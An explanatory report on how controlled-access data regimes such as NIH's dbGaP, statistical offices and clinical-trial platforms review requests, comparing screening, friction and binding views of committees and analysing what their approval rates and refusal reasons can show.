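# Approval Rates, Delays and Researcher Burden in Controlled-Access Data Regimes

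## How a request for controlled data is decided

Controlled access is the release of data only to applicants whose stated use a reviewing body has approved in advance. It lies between open publication, where anyone can download the data, and closure, where only the team that collected the data can use it. Genomic archives, national statistical offices and holders of clinical-trial records all use some form of it, because their records are detailed enough to harm the people they describe, but other researchers want to reuse them. Under the draft *Controlled-Access Data Policy* (NIH, 2025) from the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, repositories that require only registration do not count as controlled-access, and prior review of each request is a minimum condition.

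In genomics, a data access committee (DAC) reviews requests. It is usually an independent commission rather than the scientists who produced the data, which Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing*, attribute to the complexity of the studies and the ethical and legal questions around them. NIH runs such committees for dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, its central archive for studies relating people's genes to their health. *Centralized Review of Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias Biomedical Repositories* dates the archive to 2006, when cheap genotyping had begun to produce far more data than the original teams could fully use.

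### Why dbGaP controls access

People who give DNA to a study agree to particular uses of it, such as any future research or research on one disease only. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2014) made that consent the basis for deciding whether a study's data may go to an open repository or must sit behind review. The institution that submits the data reads the consent forms, certifies what they permit and records any restriction as a data use limitation, which binds everyone who later uses the data. *Consent Codes*, a paper on standard wording for these restrictions, describes participants who had agreed that only not-for-profit bodies with no interest in a commercial product could use their data. NIH's standard label for such data is "not-for-profit use only".

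The other reason is that a genome can identify the person it came from. Submitters replace the 18 identifiers listed in US health-privacy rules with random codes and keep the key themselves, so NIH never learns who the participants are. Outsiders may still be able to identify them by combining genomic data with public records. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* describes one study in which researchers used genealogical databases to link a surname to an individual's genomic data. In 2014, NIH wrote that it was "no longer ethically tenable" to strip the identifiers from a specimen and then generate research data from it without the person's consent. NIH still allows open release where participants have explicitly agreed to it.

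A scientist acting in good faith can breach a consent restriction by studying a disease that participants' consent doesn't cover, and a reviewer can catch that by reading the proposal. Re-identifying someone takes a deliberate attempt, or a leak to somebody who will make one, and reviewers are unlikely to find either in an application. Review before release therefore mostly protects consent. To prevent re-identification, NIH relies on a signed promise and on the institution that countersigns it.

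### One request, step by step

The applicant must be a senior investigator, meaning a permanent employee at about the level of a professor who oversees laboratory staff and is responsible for their conduct. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows cannot apply, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, but they may work on the data under an eligible supervisor. Applicants outside NIH log in with an eRA Commons account, which NIH uses for grant administration. Foreign institutions can also register for eRA Commons.

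The investigator opens a project, picks datasets from a list and writes a research use statement. In its *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*, dbGaP limits the statement to 2,000 characters, with a further 1,100 for a lay summary. NCBI, which runs dbGaP, says in its *GaP FAQ Archive* that the statement should cover the objectives, the study design, the analysis plan, any outside collaboration, and how the research fits the restrictions on the data. A committee therefore judges the science from roughly a page of text. The applicant also names colleagues at the same institution who will use the data and an IT director who can vouch for its computers. Some datasets also require a letter from an ethics board, without which the application cannot proceed.

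The request then goes to the applicant's own institution, where a signing official, typically someone in the office that handles research grants, must approve it before any committee sees it. By signing, the official commits the institution to NIH's *Data Use Certification Agreement*, in which the institution certifies that the research use statement is truthful, that the investigator is eligible to conduct independent research, and that the investigator is in good standing, meaning that no sanctions are known. Since January 2025, both the investigator and the signing official have also had to attest to specified security standards. The signing official can also send the request back.

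Once the official has signed, the request joins the queue of the committee responsible for the dataset. According to NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*, some committees serve a single institute, such as the National Human Genome Research Institute. One serves the four institutes for drug abuse, alcohol, ageing and mental health, and others handle the data of one large programme, such as The Cancer Genome Atlas. A project that uses both cancer and ageing data can therefore go before two committees, which need not reach the same decision. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing on the system's paperwork, confirms that committee members are federal employees.

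The committee approves the request, rejects it or returns it for revision. It explains each rejection in a comment, and the investigator may change the project and submit it again.

Approval gives the investigator access to the data for one year, and the data can be downloaded to the institution's own machines. Under the agreement, users may work only on the approved project. They must not try to identify or contact participants, sell the data or share them outside the approved group, and they must report a breach within 24 hours of finding it. dbGaP also posts the investigator's name, institution and research use statement on its public website, so that participants and other scientists can see who is using the data and for what.

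Before the year ends, the investigator either renews access, with a report on progress, publications and any violations, or closes out the project. To close out, the investigator must destroy every copy of the data except the encrypted minimum that record-keeping rules or journals require, and the signing official confirms the destruction to NIH. An investigator who does neither can lose all current access and, according to NCBI, be barred from filing new requests for a time. NIH relies on the institution's word for all of this because it cannot disable the copies itself. Under the 2014 policy, participants may have their data withdrawn from the archive, but NIH cannot always retrieve data that approved users already hold.

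### What the committee decides, and what it leaves to others

NIH wrote in 2014 that committees decide "based primarily upon conformance" between the proposed research and the data use limitations. In practice, this mostly means checking the proposal against those limitations. If a study's participants agreed to research on diabetes, a proposal on kidney damage in diabetics would fit but one on schizophrenia would not, regardless of the quality of the science or the applicant's reputation. The committee may also ask for more information if the aim of the research is unclear or if the work could harm a group, for example by stigmatising a population whose members mostly never took part. In response to comments from tribal organisations, NIH added to the 2014 policy that tribal law should also be considered when assessing the use of some data.

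The most common reasons NIH lists for rejecting a request are routine problems with the application, and none concerns whether the applicant can be trusted. The ethics-board letter may not meet the requirements, or the research use statement may conflict with the limits on how the data can be used. Other requests are rejected because the applicant is not a principal investigator, lists a collaborator at another university, or is also named as the signing official, or because an official contact gives a private email address.

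The published procedure has no step for checking whether an applicant is honest. It includes no interview, references or background check. NIH learns about the person from the rank requirement and the employer's certificate of good standing, and about the purpose from the applicant. A dishonest professor with a plausible statement about diabetes research would pass as easily as an honest one, even if the committee applied its criteria correctly.

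Under the agreement in force since 25 January 2025, users acknowledge that NIH may reject requests or terminate research where it sees significant potential for harm to participants, groups or US national security, "or for any reason at NIH's discretion". The corresponding term in the previous agreement had no such clause. A committee could now reject an applicant it distrusted, although its suspicions would have to come from somewhere other than the request form. Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled data, as it noted that September when setting security and operational standards for its repositories (NIH, 2025). The ban excludes applicants based on where their employer is located, without any inquiry into what they intend to do.

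Committees elsewhere vary, but the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which writes standards for sharing such data, describes the normal review as covering whether the request fits the consent given and whether the research team is competent to analyse the data. *A FAIR guide for data providers to maximise sharing* notes that dbGaP users contract with the US government, while users of the European Genome-phenome Archive contract with the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute, a research centre in England. It adds that international institutions do not coordinate their access standards. A researcher who needs data from both archives has to go through both procedures.

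### Consent groups and the unit of counting

Participants in the same study often sign different consents, so dbGaP sorts them into consent groups, each made up of everyone in the study who agreed to the same uses. It approves access only by group. The groups do not overlap, so a researcher who wants data on every participant needs access to every group. The system creates a separate data access request (DAR) for each group, and each request waits in its own committee's queue.

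dbGaP records a separate request for each consent group in each study, so its approval statistics depend on whether requests or projects are counted. An investigator who wants four studies, each with three consent groups, submits one project with one research statement, and the system records twelve requests. If a committee refuses access to one group because its participants consented only to cancer research, the approval rate by request is eleven out of twelve, or 92 per cent. The share of projects that got all the data they asked for is none out of one. Counting by request can also exaggerate refusals, since one careless sentence in the statement may lead to refusal of all twelve.

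Averaging over two years, NIH estimated that 1,123 investigators submit 4,430 requests a year, or about four each. Its previous filing estimated ten each. The average doesn't show how requests are distributed among investigators, since many may want one dataset while a few want dozens.

What counts as one request has also changed over time. dbGaP has grouped studies that share a consent group, a disease or a funding project into collections, twelve at its last announcement, and one request can cover a whole collection. Under the old system, each outside institution on a joint project had to file its own request with an identical title and statement, so three universities asking for one consent group produced three requests. In the replacement system that NIH described in February 2026, outside collaborators sign the same application. If this lowers the number of requests, the drop will reflect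 the new application form as much as any loss of interest in the data.

### Statistical offices and trial-data platforms

Statistical offices put more of their checks on the researcher and the place of analysis than dbGaP does, which approves a use and sends out a copy of the data. In the United Kingdom, under the Digital Economy Act 2017, a researcher who wants unpublished records about individuals or firms must first be accredited, which requires a record of quantitative work or study, a training course with a final test, and a signed declaration. A panel must also approve the project, considering, among other things, whether it serves the public good. The researcher then analyses the records inside a secure system, such as the one the Office for National Statistics runs, and cannot take them away. Staff check the tables and charts for anything that might reveal an individual before releasing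 them. The US Census Bureau works similarly through its research data centres, but outside researchers also undergo a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality, with criminal penalties for breaking it.

Platforms for clinical-trial data, such as Vivli, a non-profit organisation, or the YODA Project at Yale University, mostly handle records that drug companies and universities have collected from trial participants. The applicant submits a scientific question and an analysis plan, often with a declaration of conflicts of interest. Reviewers independent of the company then consider whether the proposal has scientific merit, which is a broader question than the one NIH's committees consider. The applicant's institution signs a data use agreement, and the analysis usually takes place in a secure online workspace, although some data owners permit downloads. Unlike data owners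 at dbGaP, companies choose which trials to list and on some platforms can decline a request. For research that NIH supports, the draft policy of December 2025 would require controlled access to individual-level clinical-trial data.

Policy researchers have proposed similar access controls for AI model weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with a copy run and alter a trained model. Developers would release the weights of more dangerous models only to people whose identity and purpose had been checked.

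## Three views of what access committees achieve

NIH, the staff of similar access offices and the researchers who apply to them largely agree on how the procedure works but disagree about what it accomplishes. One view is that committees stop unsuitable uses of the data before they begin. A second is that committees mainly burden honest applicants with delays and paperwork, while the few dishonest ones get through anyway. A third is that committees are useful because they get a named person, backed by an institution, to sign terms, which gives the data holder someone to trace and punish if the terms are broken. Some people hold parts of two of these views.

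### Committees that screen

In 2013, some commenters told NIH that its draft genomic policy did too little to prevent misuse. NIH replied in the final 2014 policy that its committees review each request on behalf of the institution that submitted the data, to respect participants' wishes. On this account, the committee represents participants who will not be consulted again, and it may turn away a careful scientist whose proposed use conflicts with those wishes. Screening is most defensible in such cases because the committee can see the conflict in the application itself.

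People close to the data supported this view when NIH (2017) invited public comments on dbGaP. Cathy Laurie of the University of Washington, whose group had helped more than 50 projects submit data, called committee review "an important component of respecting participant consent". She knew of no significant incident in which a user of dbGaP data had seriously violated consent, and she concluded that the system was very effective. Her evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because she would also have known of no incidents if few researchers wanted to misuse the data or if nobody noticed when they did. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a charity that funds research on the disease, accepted that strong review might take longer and said it appreciated the protection for patients.

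Joly, Dove and colleagues (2012) wrote *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* from inside the office that the International Cancer Genome Consortium set up to handle requests for its controlled data. The consortium began in 2008 with the aim of analysing 25,000 cancer genomes. The office's staff check the purpose and relevance of the research, the protection of participants and the security of the data. By June 2012 the office had refused nobody, but it had sent some applications back because they contained inaccurate or ambiguous information. A defender of screening would say these returns show that screening works, and a count of refusals misses them. It is harder to say whether the returns protected any participant, because the paper doesn't report whether applicants changed their research or only their wording.

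A count of refusals would also miss deterrence. A person with a bad purpose must invent an acceptable one, get an official at their employer to sign for it and, at dbGaP, accept that it will appear on a public website beside their name. Some may decide not to apply, but committees can't count applications that were never sent, so the deterrent effect is hard to support or refute.

Joly and colleagues add a benefit that doesn't depend on refusing anyone. In fields where open sharing is new, scientists may deposit more data, and sooner, if a controlled tier exists. Without one, the data might not be shared at all. They concede that figures on the frequency or seriousness of privacy breaches may not support the extra protection, but they argue that it is justified during a period of technological transition. That argument was easier to accept in 2012 than in 2026, because there is now a longer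 record to check it against.

### Committees that add friction

*Genomics and Privacy* (Greenbaum, Sboner and colleagues, 2011) compares controlled access with the public archives biologists were used to, where anyone, at a large centre or a small laboratory, could download gene-expression data with almost no effort. Under controlled access, researchers must apply for data, often after an ethics review that takes weeks or months. They may need a second authorisation if a new algorithm later suggests an analysis they did not foresee. Most small laboratories lack the staff that large centres have to secure computers, encrypt files and fill in forms. Because many academics are wary of risk and expense, Greenbaum and colleagues expect some to use open data instead and some research never to be done.

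They see little benefit to offset this. They call malicious action by researchers "extremely unlikely" and worry more about students, such as one whose careless script sends private data onto the internet. A committee could not spot that script by reading a professor's research statement. Greenbaum and colleagues object to the burden of access controls, but they take privacy seriously. They note that about 75 genetic variants are enough to single out one person, and they cite dbGaP and the cancer consortium as excellent examples of how to handle private data.

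Greenbaum and colleagues illustrated this by comparing two projects. The Personal Genome Project publishes its volunteers' genomes openly, with their consent. Since autumn 2008, more than 34,000 investigators had viewed its first participant's genome, or about 1,000 a month. The cancer consortium approved seven projects to use its controlled data between December 2010 and October 2011, or 0.00023 approvals a month per dataset by the paper's calculation.

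Joly and colleagues replied that this compares website visitors with research projects that an office had authorised. They also thought a volunteer project too different from an international collection of cancer patients' data for the comparison to mean much. Few controlled datasets were available, and the first had arrived only in January 2011, after the counting began. The second figure is also so small because it implies dividing seven projects by roughly 3,000 datasets, although one project may use many of them. Ethics review was less of an obstacle than Greenbaum and colleagues had suggested, at least by June 2012. The office asked for an approval letter only if the applicant's country required review, which was the case for one of its 19 approved projects.

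The reply discredits the ratio but leaves most of the argument about burden unanswered, because Joly and colleagues had no better measurement. They suggest that paperwork is a very small part of any serious project, which may be true for a large centre but not for a small laboratory. They also report more than 8,300 visitors to their own open portal in about a year, compared with 123 approved users of the controlled data. That comparison has the same fault as the one they criticised, and they warn that the visitors included their own staff and curious journalists.

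In 2017, dbGaP users criticised the access process in comments to NIH. Russ Altman of Stanford called dbGaP a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out, though he granted that this was not literally true. Joel Hirschhorn of the Broad Institute had a project that used nearly 100 datasets overseen by several committees. Nearly every renewal or amendment led at least one committee to ask for changes, and some of these requests contradicted those of other committees. He thought most of the individual decisions were reasonable, but said that together they dissuaded many researchers from continuing or even starting.

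Daniel MacArthur, also at the Broad, reported that a committee had denied several requests it had previously approved, which he attributed to a change in its membership. This is a bigger problem for the screening view than complaints about delay, because if the same request passes or fails depending on who sits on the committee, a refusal is poor evidence that the request was unsuitable.

Their colleague Mark Daly wrote about the risk of releasing summary statistics, which are totals and averages across a study rather than records of individuals. An attacker would already need a person's genome to learn from these statistics that the person took part. Daly saw little incentive to try, except to show it could be done, and said there were no known cases of re-identification with an illicit motive. He wanted open access to these statistics. MacArthur agreed, except for studies made up entirely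 of people from especially vulnerable groups, such as drug users. The argument is much weaker for individual genomes, and the Broad itself wanted dbGaP to keep deciding who gets access to those.

For those data, the commenters proposed less burdensome forms of control. MacArthur wanted a single committee to review each project once, with approved projects then getting automatic access to every compatible dataset, including future ones. Haixu Tang of Indiana University suggested that researchers send their programs to a trusted server, which would inspect the code, run it on the data and check the results for leaks before returning them. The Broad had examined about 132 of the letters in which institutions state their restrictions, and found that 95 per cent fitted five categories, such as disease-specific research or limits on commercial use. It argued that software could match most requests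 to these categories and leave the harder cases to committees.

The Broad's proposal has much in common with the screening view, since automating a check of purpose against consent makes sense only if the check is worth making. The proposal depends on purposes being as easy to classify as restrictions, and the letters came from one institution. NIH had already moved some way in this direction by 2014, with standard wording for restrictions and a single request covering all the data open to general research use. NIH kept the review and treated friction as a problem to fix.

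### Committees that bind

None of these writers states the binding view as a general theory, but much of it appears in what they do and propose. The cancer consortium's office based its first application form on a commercial contract for transferring research materials, but found the form too legalistic and never used it. The replacement form requires the investigator and a representative of the institution to sign an agreement that forbids, among other things, any attempt to re-identify participants. Joly and colleagues say the two signatures are partly meant to bind both parties.

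The office later stopped asking for an extensive assessment of each applicant's computer security. Applicants instead certify that they follow good practice, and the office reserves the right to audit their security documents after approval. Because legal action across borders is difficult, it relies on sanctions from the scientific community. Although the office's formal task is to verify applications, much of the protection it provides comes from researchers' promises and what they would lose by breaking them.

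NIH's 2014 policy also relies on binding users to its terms. After the complaints about misuse, NIH stated explicitly that users who break the terms may face enforcement action. Its three examples of data mismanagement or misuse were an error in recording the limits on a dataset, passing data to unapproved investigators, and doing research that the application had not described. The last two can happen only after a committee has approved somebody.

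Greenbaum and colleagues are impatient with paperwork, but they suggest binding researchers more strictly. Lawyers and bankers routinely handle confidential records under regulations with stiff penalties, and many hold licences that they can lose. Genomic researchers could likewise be licensed and lose their licences after a breach. Greenbaum and colleagues see problems with the analogy, since academics have an incentive to publish and share, and many of the people handling genomic data are students. They also propose a government-supported cloud service that would log every access for later review. This would help with the main weakness of a signed promise, that the data holder may never learn that someone has broken it. The cancer consortium's audits apply only "if warranted by the circumstances", so somebody must already have a reason for suspicion.

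Several commenters in 2017 would have kept binding terms for users but dropped some or all of the review. Pearl O'Rourke of Partners HealthCare, a hospital group, described a registration system with confirmed users, a data use agreement and an auditable record of activity. Liam Curren of Genomics plc wanted simple registration with a ban on re-identification. Both proposals covered only summary statistics. The Broad would have replaced annual renewals with a code of conduct and audits for controlled data as well.

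They disagreed on whom to bind. Lasse Folkersen of the Technical University of Denmark told NIH to drop the administrative approvals and hold researchers individually responsible. Edwin Silverman of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston also hoped to drop the institution's signature because it slowed requests. If binding is what protects participants, dropping the signature could put them at greater risk, because a university has grants and other applicants to protect and will still be there after the researcher has moved on.

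### Where the predictions differ

Suppose a repository stopped reading research statements but still verified its users and required them and their institutions to sign an agreement. The screening view predicts that more studies would go beyond participants' consent. The binding view predicts little change, because it holds that the agreement is what prevents misuse. Suppose the repository then dropped the agreement too and let anyone download the data. The binding view predicts more misuse, while the friction view predicts more research and hardly any more misuse. Nobody on any side cites such an experiment, so the dispute depends on indirect evidence.

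A high approval rate alone supports none of the three views, because the rate depends on the share of applicants who would misuse the data if approved. If such applicants were rare, a committee that caught every one of them would still approve nearly everybody. The reasons for refusal are more informative. If most refusals result from a missing letter or the wrong job title, that is evidence against the screening view, even if the approval rate is low.

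If committees work by screening out misusers, some of the applications they refuse would have led to harm, and the breaches that still occur are mostly accidents. If they work by binding researchers to agreements, breaches are discovered after approval, traced to a named person and punished with a penalty that hurts. If breaches are discovered only by luck, or the penalties are trivial, the agreements do not achieve much either.

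On the friction view, the burden of applying should deter small laboratories, newcomers and people with speculative ideas the most. Friction protects people only if it also deters some dishonest applicants, and there is no obvious reason why it should deter them as much as honest ones. Paperwork discourages those with the least to gain from finishing it, and a determined data thief may expect to gain more than a doctoral student with a side project.

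These answers may not carry over to model weights. Genomic committees can compare a proposal with participants' consent, but weights come with no equivalent record of permitted uses, so reviewers would have to judge the applicant's intentions, which dbGaP largely leaves to the employer. The friction view rests partly on Daly's point that re-identifying strangers brings little reward, and a model that could help someone plan an attack would offer more. Binding works only if the developer can tell which user leaked a copy and the leaker has something to lose, and even then, sanctioning the person who signed would not recover the copies.

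## How many requests are approved, and what the rate can show

Access committees approve roughly four fifths or more of the requests they decide. One of the earliest records comes from the Genetic Association Information Network (GAIN), which used dbGaP to release six studies of the genetics of mental illness, diabetes and psoriasis. GAIN's committee began work in June 2007. According to *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data*, the committee had received 945 project requests by the end of 2011 and approved 749 of them, or 79 per cent.

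A larger, more recent count has almost the same approval rate. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the 21 NIH repositories that restrict access to individual genomic records. Researchers sent them about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023. Committees approved around 78 per cent, with little difference between countries.

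Holders of clinical-trial records report a wider range. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) shares data from two large cancer-screening trials through a website. It approved 93 per cent of requests for the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian trial (PLCO) and 89 per cent for the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), according to *Data sharing in clinical trials* (Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues, 2017). *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) reports 100 requests for data from Johnson & Johnson's trials, of which YODA had approved 90 and rejected none.

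Two bigger platforms look much stricter. ClinicalStudyDataRequest (CSDR), a site where several drug companies list trials, had approved 484 of 757 proposals (64 per cent) by April 2024, according to its *Metrics* page. Vivli had approved 1,054 of 2,233 requests (47 per cent) by 1 October 2026, down from 55 per cent four years earlier, based on figures in Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022).

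| Data holder | Period | Unit | Approved, of submitted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN committee | June 2007 to 2011 | Project requests | 749 of 945 | 79% | *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* |
| NIH restricted repositories | Fiscal year 2023 | Requests | Not stated, of about 47,200 | Around 78% | GAO |
| NCI, PLCO trial | Nov 2012 to Oct 2016 | Requests | 199 of 215 | 93% | Zhu and colleagues |
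| NCI, NLST trial | Nov 2012 to Oct 2016 | Requests | 214 of 240 | 89% | Zhu and colleagues |
| YODA, Johnson & Johnson trials | Oct 2014 to Aug 2018 | Requests | 90 of 100 | 90% | Ross and colleagues |
| YODA, CSDR and a third platform, SOAR | 2013 to 2015 | Proposals | 154 of 234 | 66% | Zhu and colleagues |
| CSDR | May 2013 to April 2024 | Proposals | 484 of 757 | 64% | *Metrics* |
| Vivli | To late 2022 | Requests | 342 of about 621 | 55% | Clinical Research News |
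| Vivli | To 1 Oct 2026 | Requests | 1,054 of 2,233 | 47% | Vivli |

The NLST figure comes from the main text of the paper. Its opening summary gives 216 approvals, or 90 per cent.

### Why the rates do not compare

Vivli's 47 per cent is low mainly because researchers withdrew 865 requests, about three times the 281 that Vivli denied. Vivli approved 79 per cent of the requests that it either approved or denied, the same share as the GAIN committee. The totals don't show why researchers withdrew. Some may have lost interest or found other data. Others may have withdrawn after a hint that Vivli would deny their request, which would make 79 per cent an overestimate.

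Vivli's totals also overlap. Its approved, denied, withdrawn, unfinished and returned requests add up to 2,532, which is 299 more than it received. One probable reason is that a single request can go to several companies, each of which decides whether to share data from its own trials. For one proposal on body weight and cancer survival, Regeneron refused because its trials had not collected the necessary data, and Roche refused on legal, contractual or consent grounds. If a third company had approved the proposal, it might have counted as both denied and approved.

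CSDR publishes a count for each stage. Of the 757 proposals submitted, 593 passed an initial check by the companies or funders that held the data, 26 failed it, 134 lapsed because the researcher withdrew or stopped replying, and four were pending. An independent panel then approved 484 of the 593 and rejected, or advised resubmission of, 91. Another 17 lapsed because the researcher withdrew or stopped replying, and one was pending. Of the approved proposals, only 374 completed both the legal agreement and the preparation of data. CSDR could therefore accurately report an approval rate of 64 per cent of submissions or 84 per cent of the panel's decisions, while 49 per cent of submissions ended with data ready to use.

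GAIN's committee counted projects, while GAO counted requests. One dbGaP project can generate several requests, so the match between the two approval rates, 79 and 78 per cent, may be a coincidence. GAO's rate is also consistent with different outcomes for investigators. An investigator with four requests would have all of them approved only 37 per cent of the time if each had an independent 78 per cent chance, but 78 per cent of the time if all four were approved or rejected together on the basis of one research statement.

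Renewals also make the 78 per cent approval rate harder to interpret, because GAO does not state whether its 47,200 requests include them. If half were annual renewals and committees approved 95 per cent of those, the approval rate for new requests would be only 61 per cent.

NIH's other counts suggest that GAO's total mixes different kinds of requests. In its 2026 paperwork filing, NIH estimated 4,430 requests a year, less than a tenth of GAO's number. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 42,292 approvals in total up to July 2018, but no count of submissions. GAO's figures imply nearly 37,000 approvals in 2023 alone. Demand may have grown, and GAO's count covers 21 repositories, but growth would have to be extraordinary to explain the whole gap. Until NIH reconciles these counts, 78 per cent is best read as the approval rate for an unknown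 mixture of requests.

### Reasons for refusal

The reasons committees give for refusing requests mostly concern the data or the form, as NIH's do. At NCI, staff check whether the trial data can answer the applicant's question and whether the proposal is clear. They do not assess scientific merit or method, or look for duplicate projects. They refused requests mainly because the aims were not feasible with the data.

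*Did Not Meet Requirements*, CSDR's list of proposals that failed the first check, is similar. Ten are listed as not seeking anonymised patient-level data, the only thing the application is for. Others asked for information the trials had never collected, or conflicted with the sponsor's policy on consent.

At Vivli, a company's rights over its own trials often block a request. As of April 2026, Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* listed 74 entries under legal, contractual or consent provisions that prevent sharing. Roche accounts for 39 of them, including one for an ordinary study of immunotherapy in older adults with lung cancer. Another 40 entries cover requests that fell outside a company's sharing policy, and 26 cover requests for data that nobody had collected. A request to several companies can produce more than one entry, so these are not counts of requests. An applicant's chance of approval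 on such a platform depends heavily on which company ran the trial.

Only three entries are listed under commercial or litigious aims. One proposal requested data from six Pfizer pain trials to validate a "Quantitative Data Surveillance System". The proposal whose title is most likely to worry a privacy officer requested the re-identification risk scores of anonymised trial datasets. Boehringer Ingelheim refused it as out of scope. The title reads like privacy research, although an attacker could have used the same one.

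CSDR's reviewers did have an instruction to look at the applicant. The site grew out of a programme by the drug company GSK, whose first four board members described their work in Clinical Research News' *Review Board Shares Insight Into GSK's Trial Transparency Program* (2014). They allowed access by default without considering scientific merit, but GSK's programme also asked them to screen for "rogue reanalysis" by people who lacked expertise or had conflicts of interest. They worried about bad or biased science rather than harm to patients. Over the next decade, CSDR recorded two proposals that failed the first check because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. The panel's 91 negative decisions may include more, since CSDR does not break them down on that page.

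Reviewers sometimes act on a possible harm to participants. *Balancing the local and the universal in maintaining ethical access* describes how the Generation Scotland biobank, a store of samples and health data for research, assesses each proposal on its science, governance, data and materials. It once declined a proposal because the specific information requested might make participants feel "singled out". The committee could see that problem in the request itself, without having to think badly of the researcher.

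The reasons committees give for rejecting requests probably understate how often they distrust applicants. A committee that distrusts an applicant can call the research statement unclear, which is easier to defend than an accusation and less likely to start a dispute with a university. NIH officials told GAO that a small number of requests had raised doubts about the applicants' identities or the legitimacy of the request, which contributed to the exclusion of whole countries in 2024. But NIH's public list of common reasons for rejection does not include doubts about identity.

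### Requests that come back

A refusal often means that the applicant needs to revise the request. NIH allows resubmission and has a separate status for requests that need revision. CSDR usually asks for more information before rejecting a proposal, and its panel's total counts rejections and advice to resubmit together. NCI's staff ask for a new summary or new aims if a proposal is too vague.

YODA's figures give the clearest view of how often proposals succeed after being sent back. Its reviewers sent back 36 of the 100 requests for clarification or elaboration. Two of the 36 had not been resubmitted by August 2018, and YODA classed them as withdrawn. Ross and colleagues do not say how many of the rest were approved, but the totals set a minimum. YODA approved 90 requests, and only 64 had not been sent back, so at least 26 of the 36, or 72 per cent, must have been approved.

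The way a repository counts resubmissions can change its approval rate a good deal. Suppose 1,000 investigators each make one request, the committee approves 78 per cent, and all 220 unsuccessful applicants try again with the same odds. About 172 of them succeed, which brings the share of investigators approved to about 95 per cent. If each second attempt counts as a new request, the approval rate is still 78 per cent, now of 1,220 requests. Under YODA's method, a returned proposal remains the same request, so the rate would be about 95 per cent.

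This also explains why approval rates don't reflect how much each committee examines. YODA's reviewers require more of a proposal than NIH's committees do, yet YODA refused no one, while NIH's committees fail to approve about a fifth of requests. That doesn't mean YODA is more lenient, since it asks applicants to fix their proposals and keeps the file open while they do.

### Two committees with nearly the same rate

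Suppose 1,000 people apply for a dataset and 10 of them intend to misuse it. Two committees review the same applications, and each refuses 20 per cent of the 990 honest applicants for problems such as missing letters or vague statements. Each committee therefore approves 792 honest applicants.

Suppose two committees each review 1,000 applicants, 10 of whom are ill-intentioned, and both refuse 20 per cent of the other 990. The first committee cannot detect bad intent, so it refuses ill-intentioned applicants at the same 20 per cent rate. It approves 8 of the 10, and 800 applicants in total, or 80.0 per cent. The second committee detects and refuses 9 of the 10, and approves 793 applicants in total, or 79.3 per cent.

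The alert committee made one false approval and the blind committee made eight. That is a very large difference for anyone trying to protect participants, but the two approval rates differ by only 0.7 percentage points.

The general formula shows why. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of honest applicants whom a committee refuses, and *c* the share of ill-intentioned applicants whom it refuses. Then:

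approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*) + *b*(1 − *c*)

If two committees have the same *h*, their approval rates differ by *b* multiplied by the difference in *c*, which in the example is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.007. When misusers are rare, *b* is so small that a committee's skill has almost no effect on its approval rate. If 20 per cent of applicants were ill-intentioned, the blind committee would still approve 80 per cent of requests but the alert one only 66 per cent, a difference that readers would notice.

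Real approval rates are also too noisy to reveal a gap of 0.7 points. With 1,000 requests and a true rate of 80 per cent, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 1.3 points. To detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, each committee would have to decide roughly 50,000 requests, more than GAO counted across all 21 NIH repositories in a year.

Even that many requests would help only if both committees treated honest applicants identically. If the alert committee refused 19 per cent of honest applicants instead of 20, it would approve about 803 people and have the higher approval rate. Fixing a confusing form would change the rate more than learning to recognise every data thief.

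The example also makes refusal reasons a weaker test of the screening view. The alert committee refuses 207 people, 198 of them honest, so about 96 per cent of its published reasons would be missing letters and vague statements, even though it is excellent at its job. Vivli has three entries for commercial or litigious aims and well over a hundred for other reasons. That small share doesn't show that its reviewers miss people with bad aims. The three entries also don't show that the reviewers would recognise a misuser, because applicants may state a commercial aim openly.

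### Who never reaches the committee

The 1,000 applicants in the example had already chosen to apply, and that choice may affect who gets the data more than the committee does. Suppose that 1,980 honest researchers and 100 ill-intentioned people would download the data if they were open to all. Controlled access requires an employer's signature and a public listing. Half the honest researchers decide the effort isn't worth it, and nine tenths of the ill-intentioned people decide not to sign a false statement. That leaves the same 990 honest applicants and 10 others. The blind committee approves 80 per cent of each group, so 40 per cent of the honest researchers who wanted the data get them, compared with 8 per cent of the ill-intentioned people.

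In that case the regime has filtered people well, even though its committee can't tell ill-intentioned applicants from honest ones. Suppose instead that there were only 20 ill-intentioned people to begin with, and that half of them gave up, as half of the honest people did. The committee still sees 990 honest applicants and 10 ill-intentioned ones, and still approves 80 per cent of each. This time 40 per cent of each group get the data, so the regime has reduced both in the same proportion. The committee's records would be the same in both cases.

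Some of the filtering before application is recorded, mostly when it concerns whether the data are available. YODA had received 161 inquiries about unlisted trials by August 2018, and 31 of them led to a full request. The inquiries covered 207 trials, and YODA could not make 83 of those available, usually because the trial was still running or too recent, was outside the company's policy, or concerned a product that regulators had not yet approved. These 83 trials did not lower YODA's 90 per cent approval rate.

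CSDR's equivalent is larger. By September 2022, researchers had asked its member companies about roughly 1,790 trials that the site did not list, and the companies had refused 1,034 of them (58 per cent). If these were counted as refused requests, CSDR would look far more restrictive than its 64 per cent rate suggests. Such refusals have little to do with the researcher, since the company is deciding which trials to offer.

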